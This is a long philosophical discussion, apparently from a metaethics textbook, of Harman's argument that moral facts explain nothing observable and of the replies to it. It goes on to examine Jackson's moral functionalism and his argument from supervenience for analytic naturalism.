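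## Harman's argument that moral facts explain nothing we observe

Mackie needs the further claim that there is no good evidence for objective values. Gilbert Harman, a philosopher at Princeton, gave a reason to accept this claim in *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of *The Nature of Morality* (1977). He argued that the wrongness of an act never seems to help explain anything people observe, or even why they think the act is wrong. This argument does not depend on values being strange.

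### The proton and the burning cat

Harman starts with how people test moral principles against imagined cases. One principle is that if either one person or five people must die, it is always right to save the five. This gives the right answer when an emergency doctor can save either one very badly injured patient or five others. But it also implies that it would be right for a doctor to kill a healthy person who is in hospital for routine tests, to give five patients the different organs they each need. That would be wrong, so the principle fails. Physicists also test hypotheses against imagined cases, but they can run experiments too. Harman asks whether anyone can test a moral principle against the world in that way.

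Harman accepted that there are moral observations, because he counted any opinion that a person forms directly on perceiving something as an observation. Someone who turns a corner and sees children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight does not need to work out that this is wrong. That judgment draws on the person's moral outlook, but every observation draws on what the observer already thinks. Even to see that the children are burning a cat, a person has to know about children, cats, petrol and fire.

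He compared the passer-by with a physicist watching a cloud chamber, a container of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails. The physicist sees a trail and thinks, "There goes a proton." Training partly explains the thought, but it is also reasonable to suppose that a proton went through the chamber and caused the trail, which reflected light into the physicist's eye. If training and expectations alone explained the thought equally well, the thought would not be evidence of a proton.

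To explain why the passer-by thinks "That's wrong," we need to mention the children, the petrol, the burning cat and the passer-by's moral sensibility, which probably comes from their upbringing. Harman did not see what the actual wrongness could add to this explanation. Wrongness does not reflect light or otherwise affect the senses, and it seems the passer-by would have the same thought whether or not the act was wrong.

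The principle that it is wrong to cause needless suffering may still explain why burning the cat is wrong, but it does not seem to explain why the passer-by thinks so. In science, an observation counts as evidence for a principle because the principle helps explain why someone made the observation. Harman also considered that the children might burn the cat because doing so is wrong. He answered that their belief that it is wrong would then explain what they do, even if the belief were false.

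Physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, which gives us indirect evidence for it even though nobody can see the number 12 or be affected by it. Harman thought ethics lacks this kind of evidence, because he found no observation that we need a purely moral assumption to explain.

### From explanation to disbelief

Harman held that we can have evidence for claims of a certain kind only if such claims sometimes help explain our observations. If moral claims never do, we have no evidence for any moral opinion. The contrast between the two cases gives a reason for disbelief only if this principle is true.

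Harman thought this principle was too strong. Claims about the average American never explain what we observe about any particular American, but we can still have evidence for them, because facts about the average American can be defined in terms of facts about Americans. Similarly, scientists might one day explain colour vision entirely in terms of surfaces, light and the nervous system. We would then conclude that facts about colour reduce to those other facts, not that nothing has a colour. So the principle should require only that facts of a given kind either help explain observations or reduce to facts that do.

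Even with this change, moral facts are in a worse position than colours or averages. Nobody can say exactly how colours reduce to physical facts, but we constantly use colours in explanations, as when we say that a thing looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue. We never need the average American to explain an observation, but we can define the average exactly. Moral facts seem to have neither advantage, and Harman concluded that it "remains problematic" whether we have any reason to believe in them.

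Cline (2015) points out in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin* that Harman met his own challenge later in the book by reducing moral properties to descriptive ones. His conclusion is therefore not sceptical, although people often read it that way. Harman already sketches how such a reduction might work in the second chapter. A good watch is one that keeps accurate time, so its goodness may consist in facts that do explain observations, such as its agreement with the time announced on the radio. Similarly, what a person ought to do might be whatever answers to the relevant interests. But it is difficult to say which interests are relevant when they conflict, as they do in the hospital with the patient in room 306. Harman eventually defended a form of moral relativism, so his solution offers little support for stance-independent moral facts.

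### Sturgeon's counterfactual test

Nicholas Sturgeon, a philosopher at Cornell, denied that moral facts are irrelevant to what we observe in *Moral Explanations* (1985), a paper that framed the debate. According to a handout in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, he first broadened the question, arguing that it would be enough for realists if moral facts helped to explain any non-moral fact, such as an action or a political change. He also argued that it doesn't matter whether someone can devise an explanation that leaves out moral facts, since a determined sceptic can devise explanations of our experience that leave out physical objects.

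Sturgeon then proposed testing whether a moral fact is relevant to an explanation by asking what would have happened without it. If an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining some fact, then that fact would still have been true, and we could have explained it just as well, if the assumption had been false.

One of his examples is Hitler's moral depravity. To imagine Hitler without it, we have to imagine a man without his racism, paranoia and self-aggrandisement. That man would never have set out to murder Europe's Jews, and we would probably not think of him as depraved. So Hitler's depravity passes the test as part of the explanation of both what he did and what we think of him.

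Another example concerns the history of slavery. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2021) quotes Sturgeon asking why vigorous and fairly widespread moral opposition to slavery first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Slavery was already very old and existed throughout the New World, but the opposition arose mainly in Britain, France and the French- and English-speaking parts of North America. Sturgeon answers that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier slavery or slavery in Latin America. If it had been less bad, it would have involved less suffering, and opposition would probably have grown more slowly.

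Sturgeon applies the same reasoning to the example of the cat. If the children had not been doing anything wrong, they would not have been cruel to the cat. They might have been stroking it, and then the passer-by would not have condemned them.

Some moral judgments fail this test. Someone who hates children and assumes that any child having fun is up to no good would condemn them even if they were doing nothing wrong, so wrongness does not help explain that person's judgment. Sinclair (2012), in *Expressivist Explanations*, describes a man who thinks that burning cats is wrong only because scripture forbids it. If burning did not hurt cats, it might be permissible, but he would still condemn it. Whether someone's judgments depend on the moral facts is therefore partly an empirical question about that person.

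Harman may instead have been asking whether the passer-by would still condemn the act if it were not wrong but everything non-moral, including the fire and the cat's pain, stayed the same. Sturgeon agreed that the answer may well be yes. But this supposes that the passer-by's moral outlook is wildly mistaken, and the same problem arises in physics if we suppose that the physicist's theory is wildly mistaken. Even if such trails had nothing to do with protons, the physicist would still think "There goes a proton." So moral facts, like physical facts, fail the test on this reading although they pass it on the first.

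Sturgeon is right that the two observations, taken one at a time, do not differ in the way Harman claimed, because each is evidence only if the observer's background beliefs are roughly correct. But people may check those beliefs differently in the two cases. Physicists can check the connection between trails and protons with other instruments and with predictions that might fail, whereas people check the connection between cruelty and wrongness mainly against more moral judgments, which a sceptic will say come from the same upbringing. Harman's contrast is more convincing as a claim about whole bodies of theory than as a claim about two snap judgments.

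Sturgeon also assumes for the sake of argument that there are moral facts, and asks whether they would explain anything. His examples are meant to show that people who already believe Hitler was depraved have no reason to stop just because Harman saw nothing for Hitler's depravity to explain. Because the examples assume that there are moral facts, they cannot show an error theorist that Hitler was depraved.

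### Whether wrongness is an idle by-product

Harman replied in 1986 that a fact can pass Sturgeon's test without explaining anything. For example, if a child with measles had no rash, the child would probably not have measles and so would not have a fever. But the rash does not explain the fever, because the virus causes both. Harman argued that moral facts could also pass the test while being epiphenomenal, meaning that they are by-products with no effects of their own.

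An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture applies the objection to a moral case. Alice keeps her word, and Charles comes to believe that she is good. If she had not been good, she would not have kept her word, and Charles would have been less impressed. Her goodness therefore passes the test, but her keeping her word seems to fully explain Charles's belief. With measles, we can tell that the rash is a by-product and does not cause the fever by imagining the virus without the rash, since the fever would remain. We cannot do the same for Alice's goodness, because supervenience rules out an Alice who is the same in every natural respect but not good. The test therefore cannot show whether her goodness contributes anything.

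Sturgeon replied that this reasoning would prove too much. As Cline explains, one could argue in the same way that psychological states cause nothing because the physical states underlying them do all the causing, and that DNA causes nothing because its particles do. Few of Harman's allies want to accept these conclusions about beliefs, desires or genes.

Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon shows what has gone wrong in such cases. A pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to produce the peck, but its being red was also relevant, since the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red. Scarlet is one way of being red, so the fact that scarlet was enough does not make red irrelevant.

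If Alice's goodness consists in such things as keeping her word, it is more like redness and can help explain what we observe. If it is a further property that merely accompanies them, it is more like the rash, and Harman's description seems fair. In *Moral explanation and the special sciences* (2003), Majors argues that, given contemporary ethical naturalism, moral properties have causal effects if the properties studied by sciences such as psychology and biology do. This is a good defence of naturalists who already have an account of how moral properties relate to natural ones, but it does not supply that account.

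### Program explanation

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit described another way in which a property can explain an event without producing it. Suppose that a sealed glass jar cracks because the water in it is boiling. Particular molecules hit the glass and break it, but if they had missed, others would have broken it instead. The boiling ensures that some molecules will hit the glass hard enough, without giving the glass an extra push. Jackson and Pettit compared this with the way a computer program ensures a result while the circuits do the physical work. They called an explanation by the molecules a process explanation and an explanation by the boiling a program explanation.

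Some higher-level explanations don't add information in this way. *Moral realism and program explanation* (2007), by Mark Nelson, quotes Jackson and Pettit on a glass that breaks because it is fragile. In their view, someone who understands the molecular structure that made the glass break learns nothing more from being told it was fragile, because being fragile just means having some such structure. The explanation that the water was boiling does add information, about what would have happened if other molecules had been involved.

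Alexander Miller suggested in 2003 that Sturgeon could use this idea, though Sturgeon had not put his own reply in these terms. For example, injustice to the working classes is claimed to have caused the Russian revolution of 1917, but the direct causes might have been hunger, dangerous work and arbitrary arrests. The injustice would still explain the revolution if it ensured that some grievance or other would be serious enough to start one. Moral facts would then help explain events without directly causing them.

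Miller then rejected his own suggestion, arguing that we need program explanations only because our knowledge is limited. A being who knew all about the individual molecules, including what they would have done in other circumstances, would not need to mention the boiling. If such a being could also do without moral explanations, those explanations give us no reason to believe in moral properties.

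Nelson replied that this being would still be missing an explanation. Suppose it knows which molecules were next in line to strike the glass. It can work out that these would have cracked the jar if the first ones had missed, so the jar would have cracked anyway. But explaining one fact does not necessarily explain everything that follows from it. To explain why the jar would have cracked anyway, the being has to mention that the water was boiling. Nelson added that if higher-level facts are indispensable for something as closely tied to molecules as boiling, they are even more likely to be indispensable in ethics, where the tie to lower-level facts is looser.

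Field (2010), in *Can Program Explanation Confer Ontological Rights*, defends Miller by arguing that the truth of a claim about what would have happened depends on context. In Field's view, a being with unlimited knowledge would also know the relevant context, and could explain without a program explanation why the jar would still have cracked.

Even if Field and Miller are right, their standard is too demanding to support Harman's claim that moral facts are in a worse position than scientific facts, because boiling water, a respectable scientific fact, fails it too. A more serious problem for realists is that injustice may not ensure the right sort of cause. Boiling guarantees fast molecules in the jar, but injustice does not guarantee anger, because people can suffer it without noticing or be too weak to protest. People may also rebel against an imagined injustice. Their beliefs about their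 treatment may therefore explain a revolution more accurately than injustice does.

### Whether moral explanations are the best ones

Leiter develops this kind of objection in *Moral Facts and Best Explanations* (2001), arguing that Harman and Sturgeon misdirected the debate by asking whether moral facts are relevant to explanations. Realists who appeal to explanation claim that we may infer the existence of whatever belongs to the best explanation of our experience. Relevance is not enough to justify that inference, because a fact can be relevant to an explanation that is much worse than its rivals.

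Leiter compares explanations by two criteria from the philosopher Paul Thagard: consilience, which increases with the number of different classes of facts a theory explains, and simplicity, which decreases when a theory needs special assumptions to deal with particular cases. Leiter thinks that naturalistic accounts of moral judgment do better on both than accounts that appeal to moral facts. Freud's account is that a child's aggression turns inward and becomes conscience, while others appeal to evolution. These theories explain many things apart from moral judgment. Leiter observes that serious empirical researchers, by contrast, do not appeal to moral facts in their work.

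Leiter's demand is fair, because a principle about the best explanation cannot support belief in things that appear only in worse ones. The rival explanations he offers are less convincing. He admits that assuming Freud was right is controversial. A theory of where conscience comes from also does not by itself explain why the passer-by condemns burning the cat but not stroking it, and a full explanation will have to mention the cruelty. If wrongness consists in facts such as cruelty, the naturalistic explanation includes it under another name. Allan Gibbard, whose evolutionary account Leiter uses, agreed that the biological function of moral judgments does not alone rule out facts for them to match, but he found no suitable kind of fact.

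Leiter also objects to particular moral explanations, and Cline reports two of his objections. One is that people's perception of honesty explains trust at least as well as honesty does. The other is that "Hitler was morally depraved" only restates what we wanted to explain. The second objection is overstated, because "depraved" also implies that Hitler was not acting from ignorance or under threat. But a historian who describes his hatred and ambition tells us everything useful that the word implies, and much more.

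The appeal to perceptions often works less well. Sinclair gives the example of a man who thrives because his parents treated him decently, which might be true even if neither he nor they ever thought of it as decent. In other cases the perception itself needs explaining. People in apartheid South Africa thought there was racial oppression, and the obvious reason is that there was. Critics can reply that facts about passes, police and voting rights explain this belief. Sturgeon's claim about slavery faces the same reply, because "worse" stands for facts about suffering that one could describe without any moral word. The moral word may still pick out what the hardships had in common, as "red" does for the shades that the pigeon pecks at. Whether it does so better than a psychological word such as "suffering" depends on the case, and realists have done little of the historical work needed to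 find out.

Even if some moral explanations are good, they may not favour realism. Sinclair argues that expressivists can also accept them, as program explanations, without believing in a separate realm of moral facts to which judgments respond. An expressivist can sincerely say that injustice caused a revolution. A moral explanation therefore supports realism only if expressivists cannot accept it equally well.

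### Whether we should believe only in what explains

Harman's opponents can also reject the requirement that moral facts explain something, but there is a good reason to accept it. Gibbard asks us to imagine that scientists made up the theory of evolution because they dimly realised it would give them the cultural role of priests, and that the supposed traces of evolution played no part. Anyone who learned this would stop believing in evolution. Sinclair concludes that we know something only if the fact itself can help explain why we believe it. He thinks this holds even for mathematics, where the explanation is not causal: Jane believes that 7 + 5 = 12 because 7 + 5 is 12.

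Judith Jarvis Thomson objected that evidence need not work this way. Dark clouds, for example, are evidence that it will rain, though the coming rain does not explain the clouds or our seeing them. They are evidence because they explain both the rain and our expecting it. A realist can similarly claim that the cat's suffering both makes the act wrong and causes the passer-by to condemn it, so the judgment can be a good sign of wrongness even if wrongness has no effects.

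Harman had accepted part of this. He wrote that if we accept the principle that causing needless suffering is wrong, seeing the burning cat is evidence of wrongdoing. But he asked what evidence we have for the principle. We trust clouds as a sign of rain because people have often seen both, but nobody can observe wrongness independently of moral judgment to check that it goes with suffering. Thomson's point therefore helps explain how we can have evidence that particular acts are wrong, but not how anyone knows the principles.

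Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's *Moral Theory and Explanatory Impotence* (1988) raises a different problem. Anyone who applies Harman's requirement has to decide which explanation is best, and this is an evaluative judgment, since it implies that we have most reason to accept that explanation. A proton explains the trail in the cloud chamber, but the fact that this explanation is better than its rivals does not seem to explain anything the physicist sees. If we may believe only in facts that help explain observations, it seems we may not believe that any explanation is better than another, and then we cannot apply the requirement. A philosopher who makes an exception for facts about which explanations are better needs a reason not to make one for moral facts.

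The natural reply is to reduce the evaluation of explanations to ordinary facts. Perhaps a better explanation is just one that covers more facts with fewer special assumptions, and perhaps such explanations have a record of making true predictions. Harman can consistently give this reply, because he allowed moral facts on the same condition, that they reduce to ordinary facts. The reply is not open to philosophers who think that "best" expresses an irreducible demand on what we believe. Sayre-McCord's argument, like Cuneo's argument about reasons for belief, is effective against these philosophers, but it does not show that there are moral facts.

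The requirement may also fail its own test more directly, because the claim that we should believe only in what helps explain observations does not itself seem to help explain any observation. Its defenders could reply that it is a rule of method, and that such rules do not have to meet the standard they set for beliefs. But then they need to explain why a realist who follows a different rule is mistaken. The rule's success in science does not settle this, because that success came in studying causes.

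In *Making Sense of Explanatory Objections to Moral Realism*, Elizabeth Tropman considers several reasons for putting morality to an explanatory test and finds that none reveals a special problem for realists. Tilley (2020), in *Moral Explanations of Moral Beliefs*, criticises her response to one version of the challenge and places that response in a long tradition of dismissing sceptical challenges as ill-conceived. Gibbard's example makes it hard to dismiss this challenge entirely. Even if moral facts need not cause our moral beliefs, it would be worrying if the two were unconnected.

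### The replies open to realists

Reductive naturalists can accept Harman's requirement in full. If wrongness is identical with some natural property that the passer-by responds to, it helps explain the passer-by's judgment. These naturalists must then say which property it is, or at least give a reason to believe that there is such a property even though nobody can yet identify it. The property also must not depend on anyone's attitudes, or they will have explained moral judgment without finding objective values.

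Non-reductive naturalists, such as Sturgeon, have a harder task because they need moral properties that explain things and that can't be captured in non-moral terms. Oppression is their most promising example, and Peter Railton, a reductive naturalist, has similarly linked injustice to social unrest. But Cline argues that such examples are convincing because words like "oppressive," "honest" and "kind" have so much descriptive content. Pekka Väyrynen has argued that the meanings of these words contain no evaluation, and that speakers convey one only because they share certain values. If he is right, "Kindness encourages friendship" is not a moral explanation unless both kindness and moral properties reduce to something descriptive. Non-reductive naturalists would then lose their best examples and be left with explanations that use words like "good" and "right," such as the claim that Mother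 Teresa's goodness won her a Nobel Prize. Cline admits that Väyrynen's view is controversial.

Most non-naturalists reject the requirement because they do not think that moral facts cause anything. Majors (2007), in *Moral explanation*, thinks they should stay open to the possibility that moral properties have a causal role. Such a role would be hard to reconcile with the causal closure of the physical. Non-naturalists who reject the requirement need another justification for believing in moral facts. David Enoch offers one by arguing that we cannot deliberate without them. These non-naturalists must also explain how our moral beliefs could be correct more often than by luck if moral facts played no part in producing them.

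## Analytic naturalism and Jackson's moral functionalism

In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), which draws on his work with Philip Pettit, Frank Jackson described a method for finding out which natural property wrongness is. He argued separately that wrongness must be some natural property even if nobody ever finds out which. Philosophers call his view moral functionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the most influential current form of analytic naturalism, the view that moral words can be defined in non-moral ones.

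### Finding what fills a role

Jackson first asks what role a concept plays, and then what fills that role. Anyone who has the concept of water knows that water is clear and tasteless, fills rivers and falls as rain. These obvious truths, or platitudes, describe a role, and chemists discovered that H2O fills it. They needed the platitudes to know what to investigate. Someone who thought water was the intoxicating ingredient of wine would have ended up with a theory of alcohol. This approach is nicknamed "the Canberra Plan". Robinson's *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan* treats Jackson's view as its main representative in ethics.

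Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, sort the platitudes about morality into three kinds. Input clauses lead from non-moral descriptions to moral ones, as in "Killing is typically wrong." Internal role clauses connect moral words with each other, such as the claim that the best act is always permissible. Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour, such as the claim that people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians. Jackson and Pettit call the whole network folk morality and think each moral word gets its meaning from its place in it.

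This seems to make every definition circular, because platitudes about what is right also contain words like "good" and "reason". Jackson avoids the circle by defining all the moral words at once, with a technique that David Lewis developed from the work of the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. Suppose that folk morality consisted of only three platitudes:

1. Relief from pain is good.
2. There is reason to do an act to the extent that it would bring about good things.
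3. The right act is the one that there is most reason to do.

Replacing being good with *x*, being supported by reasons with *y*, and being right with *z* gives a single claim, known as a Ramsey sentence: there are properties *x*, *y* and *z* such that relief from pain has *x*, an act has *y* to the extent that it would bring about things that have *x*, and an act has *z* if and only if it has more *y* than any alternative. The sentence contains no moral words, but it still describes three roles. Being relief from pain can fill the first role, relieving pain the second, and relieving more pain than any alternative the third. If a nurse has one dose of morphine for two patients, one in agony and one with a mild headache, the right act is to give it to the patient in agony.

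More generally, we can write folk morality as one long sentence T(M1, ..., Mn), where M1 to Mn are the moral terms and M1 stands for rightness. Then an act is right if and only if there are properties x1, ..., xn such that T(x1, ..., xn) is true and the act has x1.

In the toy example, the second and third platitudes contain only moral words. Without the first, being painful could fill the role of goodness, which would make the most cruel act right. Michael Smith, who accepts much of Jackson's approach, raises a related difficulty, which he calls the permutation problem. Even with all three platitudes, *x* could be the property of being either relief from pain or a new stamp in somebody's collection, so the right act might be to buy stamps.

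Real folk morality contains many more platitudes, and these would rule out stamps. But Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that Jackson assumes exactly one set of properties satisfies folk morality. If its platitudes are weak enough to guarantee that some set satisfies them, several sets may do so. Jackson and Pettit allow for some indeterminacy, which is reasonable if the rival sets differ only on borderline cases.

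### Whether the platitudes give moral words their meaning

Jackson and Pettit's main evidence is the way people argue about moral theories. Critics of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, object that it sometimes requires us to punish the innocent. This objection concerns input clauses. The objection that utilitarianism requires the best act however great the sacrifice concerns internal role clauses, and the objection that nobody could live up to it concerns output clauses. Jackson and Pettit think that if utilitarians could answer all three objections, the debate would be over, because utilitarianism would make true the clauses that give moral words their meaning.

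This is a good description of how moral philosophers argue, but a non-naturalist can explain it differently. They can treat the same clauses as our best evidence about rightness, and would also accept a theory that fitted them all. Jackson and Pettit reply by asking what else could fix the meanings of moral words. Intending to mean what other people mean is not enough, because an intention can fail. In *On ethical naturalism and the philosophy of language*, Jackson also rejects the popular view that causal connections between words and properties fix their meanings.

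Even if the platitudes give moral words their meaning, it remains open whether anything fills the roles they describe. Someone could insist that rightness must be a property for which believing that an act has it guarantees wanting the act done, and then argue that there is no such property. Moral functionalism would then lead to an error theory like Mackie's. Jackson and Pettit prefer to relax such demands, as physicists did when they found that atoms can be split. They argue that moral language is too useful for its terms to apply to nothing.

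The other question is whether the property that fills a role is natural. Describing a property in non-moral words does not make it natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "the subject of *Principia Ethica*" refers to goodness without using a moral word, and Moore could have accepted that description. Jackson and Pettit insist that their definitions leave no property that only moral words can capture. But they admit that the definitions allow the properties that fill the roles to be of a kind that natural science does not describe, so Jackson needs his separate argument.

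### The direct argument from supervenience

Suppose, for simplicity, that only three wrong acts were possible: torturing a cat for fun (N1), robbing a bank to pay for a holiday (N2), and breaking a promise to visit a dying friend in order to watch television (N3). Each label stands for a complete natural description of the act, including its motives, circumstances and effects, because breaking the promise might be fine if the roads were flooded. The argument is as follows.

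1. Two possible acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some natural way.
2. So any possible act that has N1 is wrong, because it matches a wrong act in every natural respect. The same is true of N2 and N3.
3. Any possible wrong act has N1, N2 or N3, because the list is complete.
4. So, necessarily, an act is wrong if and only if it has the disjunctive property of being N1 or N2 or N3.
5. If two properties necessarily belong to exactly the same things, they are the same property.
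6. A disjunction of natural properties is itself a natural property.
7. So wrongness is a natural property.

The real list would be enormous and perhaps infinite. Nobody could write it out, but the argument requires only that the disjunctive property exists. Jackson speaks of "descriptive" properties, which may include supernatural ones, so a naturalist must add that the descriptions mention nothing supernatural.

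The first premise is supervenience, which most non-naturalists accept. Williamson objects that Jackson states it in a form too weak to support his conclusion. Jackson claims that if two whole worlds are exactly alike descriptively, they are exactly alike ethically. But a perfectly symmetrical world could contain two acts with the same complete natural description. Jackson's version allows one to be right and the other wrong, as long as every naturally identical world has the same split. The argument needs the stronger claim that naturally identical acts are ethically alike, which Williamson considers more dubious. However, few people who accept supervenience would accept such a split, so Jackson can adopt the stronger claim without losing much support.

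### Whether properties that always go together are identical

The fifth premise is much more controversial. Every possible triangular figure (one with three angles) is also trilateral (it has three straight sides). Critics say that being triangular and being trilateral are nonetheless different properties, because one concerns angles and the other sides. Suikkanen, in *Non-Naturalism*, lists further supposed counterexamples, such as the properties of being the only even prime number and being the positive square root of 4.

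Jackson and Bart Streumer answer that each pair is a single property with two descriptions. They also worry that if such properties could be distinct, there would be absurdly many of them, since we can make up any number of descriptions that necessarily apply to the same things. But a critic can agree that most such descriptions pick out the same property and still make some exceptions.

Suikkanen tries to break the deadlock with Leibniz's law, which implies that if two things are identical, whatever is true of one is true of the other. If anything is true of wrongness but not of the long disjunction, they are different properties. Jackson's defenders could respond with a theory on which a property is just a pairing of each possible world with the set of things that have the property there. On that theory, properties that necessarily belong to the same things are identical. But a non-naturalist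 has no reason to accept it, and Suikkanen concludes that the direct argument does not by itself strengthen the case against non-naturalism.

The premise that properties are identical whenever they necessarily go together may also have a consequence that naturalists don't want. Suppose that God exists necessarily and necessarily forbids all wrong acts and no others. Then being forbidden by God would necessarily go together with the long disjunction, and by Jackson's reasoning it would be a natural property. Moberger (2019), in *Hume's Dictum and Metaethics*, argues that naturalists and supernaturalists should reject the premise too. Readers have a good reason to agree if they find the premise less obvious than the claim that being forbidden by God is not a natural property.

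### Long disjunctions and baldness

Some philosophers deny that a disjunction of natural properties must be natural. Majors (2005), in *Moral Discourse and Descriptive Properties*, argues that inferring this violates constraints on natural kinds. For example, the property of being a penguin or a teaspoon combines two ordinary properties, but it has no use in any science. Heathwood gives a moral version of the worry. If pleasure and knowledge are both good in themselves, a reductionist seems forced to say that goodness is the property of being one or the other. But goodness seems to be something the two have in common.

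Jackson agrees that excessively disjunctive properties are suspect, because they cannot cause anything, but he denies that all long disjunctions are excessive. Indefinitely many arrangements of hair make a person bald, yet baldness is an unmysterious property that we usually recognise at a glance. Jackson thinks the same may be true of rightness.

The comparison with baldness shows that a property can be legitimate even if we could never finish listing its instances. But bald heads all have little hair, so we can say roughly what they have in common. Unless wrong acts also share something that we could in principle describe without moral words, wrongness is more like the property of being either a penguin or a teaspoon, which groups unrelated things.

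Jackson argues that there must be some such pattern, using the word "rational" as his example. We can apply the word to new cases and use it to inform each other, and since "we are finite beings; we do not work by magic", we must have picked up a pattern. The same reasoning seems to apply to "wrong". A non-naturalist can reply that the pattern is wrongness itself. To rule that out, Jackson would have to show that we could learn to use "wrong" only by responding to a natural similarity. This is plausible if wrongness has no effect on our senses, but his argument then depends on a claim about moral knowledge that non-naturalists reject.

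Even if the direct argument is sound, it does not establish moral realism. Allan Gibbard, an expressivist, accepts a similar argument. He imagines a person who has decided what to do in every possible situation: act A1 in circumstances C1, act A2 in C2, and so on. For this person, being the thing to do is the same as being A1 in C1, or A2 in C2, or any of the rest. Gibbard concludes that words like "ought" pick out a natural property, although he thinks their meaning lies in planning.

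Streumer (2011), in *Are normative properties descriptive properties?*, argues that if normative properties were descriptive, we could say which descriptive properties they are, and that Jackson has not shown that we can. If normative properties are not descriptive, and the direct argument shows that they cannot be anything else, then there are no normative properties. So the direct argument helps realists only if they can also identify these properties, and Jackson relies on his method of roles to do that.

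### Mature folk morality

Because people's moral opinions are often inconsistent and sometimes appalling, Jackson fixes the roles using mature folk morality rather than current folk morality. Mature folk morality is the network that people would end up with after removing inconsistencies and settling their disagreements through debate and critical reflection. It might be a long list of principles and cases or a short one. If utilitarians won every argument, rightness could be the property of producing the most happiness.

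Jackson also uses this idea to answer Moore's open question argument. Asking "This is pleasant, but is it good?" is partly asking what mature folk morality will imply about pleasure. Nobody knows yet, so the question is open even if the correct analysis would eventually answer it. Yablo's *Red, Bitter, Best* quotes Jackson's reply to someone who still finds the question open after the debate is over. Jackson says we should "dig in our heels" and treat the doubt as a leftover from the Platonic idea that "right" is mysteriously attached to a form.

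On Jackson's view, morality can be objective even though people's moral beliefs help determine what moral words mean. Mature folk morality determines which property the word "wrong" stands for, but not which acts have that property. Similarly, English speakers' habits make "water" stand for H2O, but have no effect on whether lakes contain H2O. If the property is one such as causing needless suffering, an act can have it whatever anyone believes or wants. Moral functionalism can therefore be a form of moral realism, provided that the property that fills the role does not itself consist in people's attitudes.

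### Whether "mature" is a moral word

Yablo objects that a later morality need not be a better one. Future people might reach agreement through bad analogies or by giving in to self-interest, and we would have no reason to defer to them. We should defer only to people who had thought carefully, reasonably and with due concern for everyone. But "reasonably" and "due concern" are evaluative, so Jackson has not yet explained morality in non-evaluative terms.

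Jackson could try to define "reasonable" the way he defines "right", as whatever fills its role in our mature theory, which here is a theory of reasons. That theory is the one we would reach by developing our present views in the most reasonable way. Suppose one community learns to trust experiments and another learns to trust its elders, and each ends up with a theory of reasons on which its own development was reasonable. We cannot use the definition to determine which development was the reasonable one unless we already know.

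Alternatively, Jackson could define maturity without evaluative words, perhaps as the state people would reach if they kept debating until nobody changed their mind. This avoids the circularity, but we can again ask Moore's question: "People would agree on this after endless debate, but is it right?" They might agree only because one side was more persistent. Jackson and Pettit's latest statement does not remove the difficulty, since it describes mature folk morality as the result of dropping "attitudes we rightly realize need to be jettisoned", and "rightly" is an evaluative word.

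This is the most serious objection to moral functionalism as a reduction. It is less of a problem for the weaker claim that moral words form a network and that we should look for properties that fit it. A naturalist could accept that claim without trying to define every evaluative word in non-evaluative terms.

### Dissenters and lasting disagreement

If the platitudes of mature folk morality give moral words their meaning, someone who rejects enough of them is not using those words in the usual sense. But a dissenter may understand the words and think that everyone else is making a moral mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes an objection of this kind to Nick Zangwill. Yablo thinks we want to leave room for a brilliant iconoclast who shows that we have been unreasonable all along. He thinks it would be dogmatic to reply that this person means something else by "reasonable".

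Jackson and Pettit answer that meanings and verdicts are never fully independent. People can disagree about which substances are poisonous only if they agree about what it takes to be poisonous. This explains why people who disagree must share some ground, and it allows a dissenter to reject a few platitudes and keep the rest. But it does not show that the shared ground must include the particular moral opinions that survive a long debate. Two people might share only the idea that calling an act wrong counts against doing it, and still seem to disagree about ethics.

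The same problem arises on a larger scale if debate never produces agreement. Jackson wrote in 1998 that folk morality is committed to convergence, since otherwise we would not bother to argue. Yablo replies that people may argue because they hope for agreement without expecting it. He adds that Jackson thinks ordinary people are too sensible to assume that all red things share a single distinctive kind, because that could easily turn out false. Assuming that morality will converge is risky in the same way. Michael Smith, whose theory also relied on convergence, allows in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) that folk moral thinking may be more diverse than he had imagined.

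Without convergence, different groups would have different mature moralities, and "right" would stand for a different property in each. One group could truly call an act right while another truly called it not right. Jackson conceded in 1998 that this would be a form of relativism. Jackson and Pettit now accept that some apparent moral disagreements may be merely verbal. They add that every theory of moral language must allow that speakers might mean different things.

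An example that Jackson adapted from a 1991 paper of his makes this concession harder to accept. In *The Moral Problem: A Correction to the Key Thought* (2024), he describes Jane, a doctor whose patient has a serious but not life-threatening disease. Drug B would very probably cure him partially. Of drugs A and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and as far as Jane can tell, each is equally likely to be the cure. In fact, drug A is the cure.

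Smith holds in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that the right act is the one we would want to do if we were fully rational, which includes having all relevant true beliefs. Jackson uses the case against this view. A fully informed Jane would want to give drug A, but Jackson thinks she ought to give drug B, because it is immoral to take unjustified risks with someone's life even if the gamble succeeds. If he is mistaken and she ought to give drug A, Smith still has to explain why a conscientious doctor would believe that giving drug B is right and give it for that reason, when it is the one drug she knows she would not want to give if she were fully informed.

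Jackson suggests that Smith drop the requirement of full information. Jackson himself thinks that what a person ought to do depends partly on desire "but on much else besides". This view fits moral functionalism, in which the connection between moral belief and motivation is only one part of the network.

But Jackson reports that careful thinkers disagree about Jane. Some favour drug A, some favour drug B, and others say that "ought" has two senses and that there is nothing to dispute. He finds this last answer very hard to believe. He makes the same point about consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, and deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they have the best outcomes. Giving each side its own "ought" would not show that they agree.

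He is surely right about that, but moral functionalism implies that they would mean different things if their disagreement lasted and involved enough of the network. A dispute about one medical case is too small for that. The dispute between consequentialists and deontologists concerns much of the network and has gone on for a long time. If it never ends, each side may be describing an objective property, but no further moral fact in Jackson's theory would determine which of the two properties people ought to care about.

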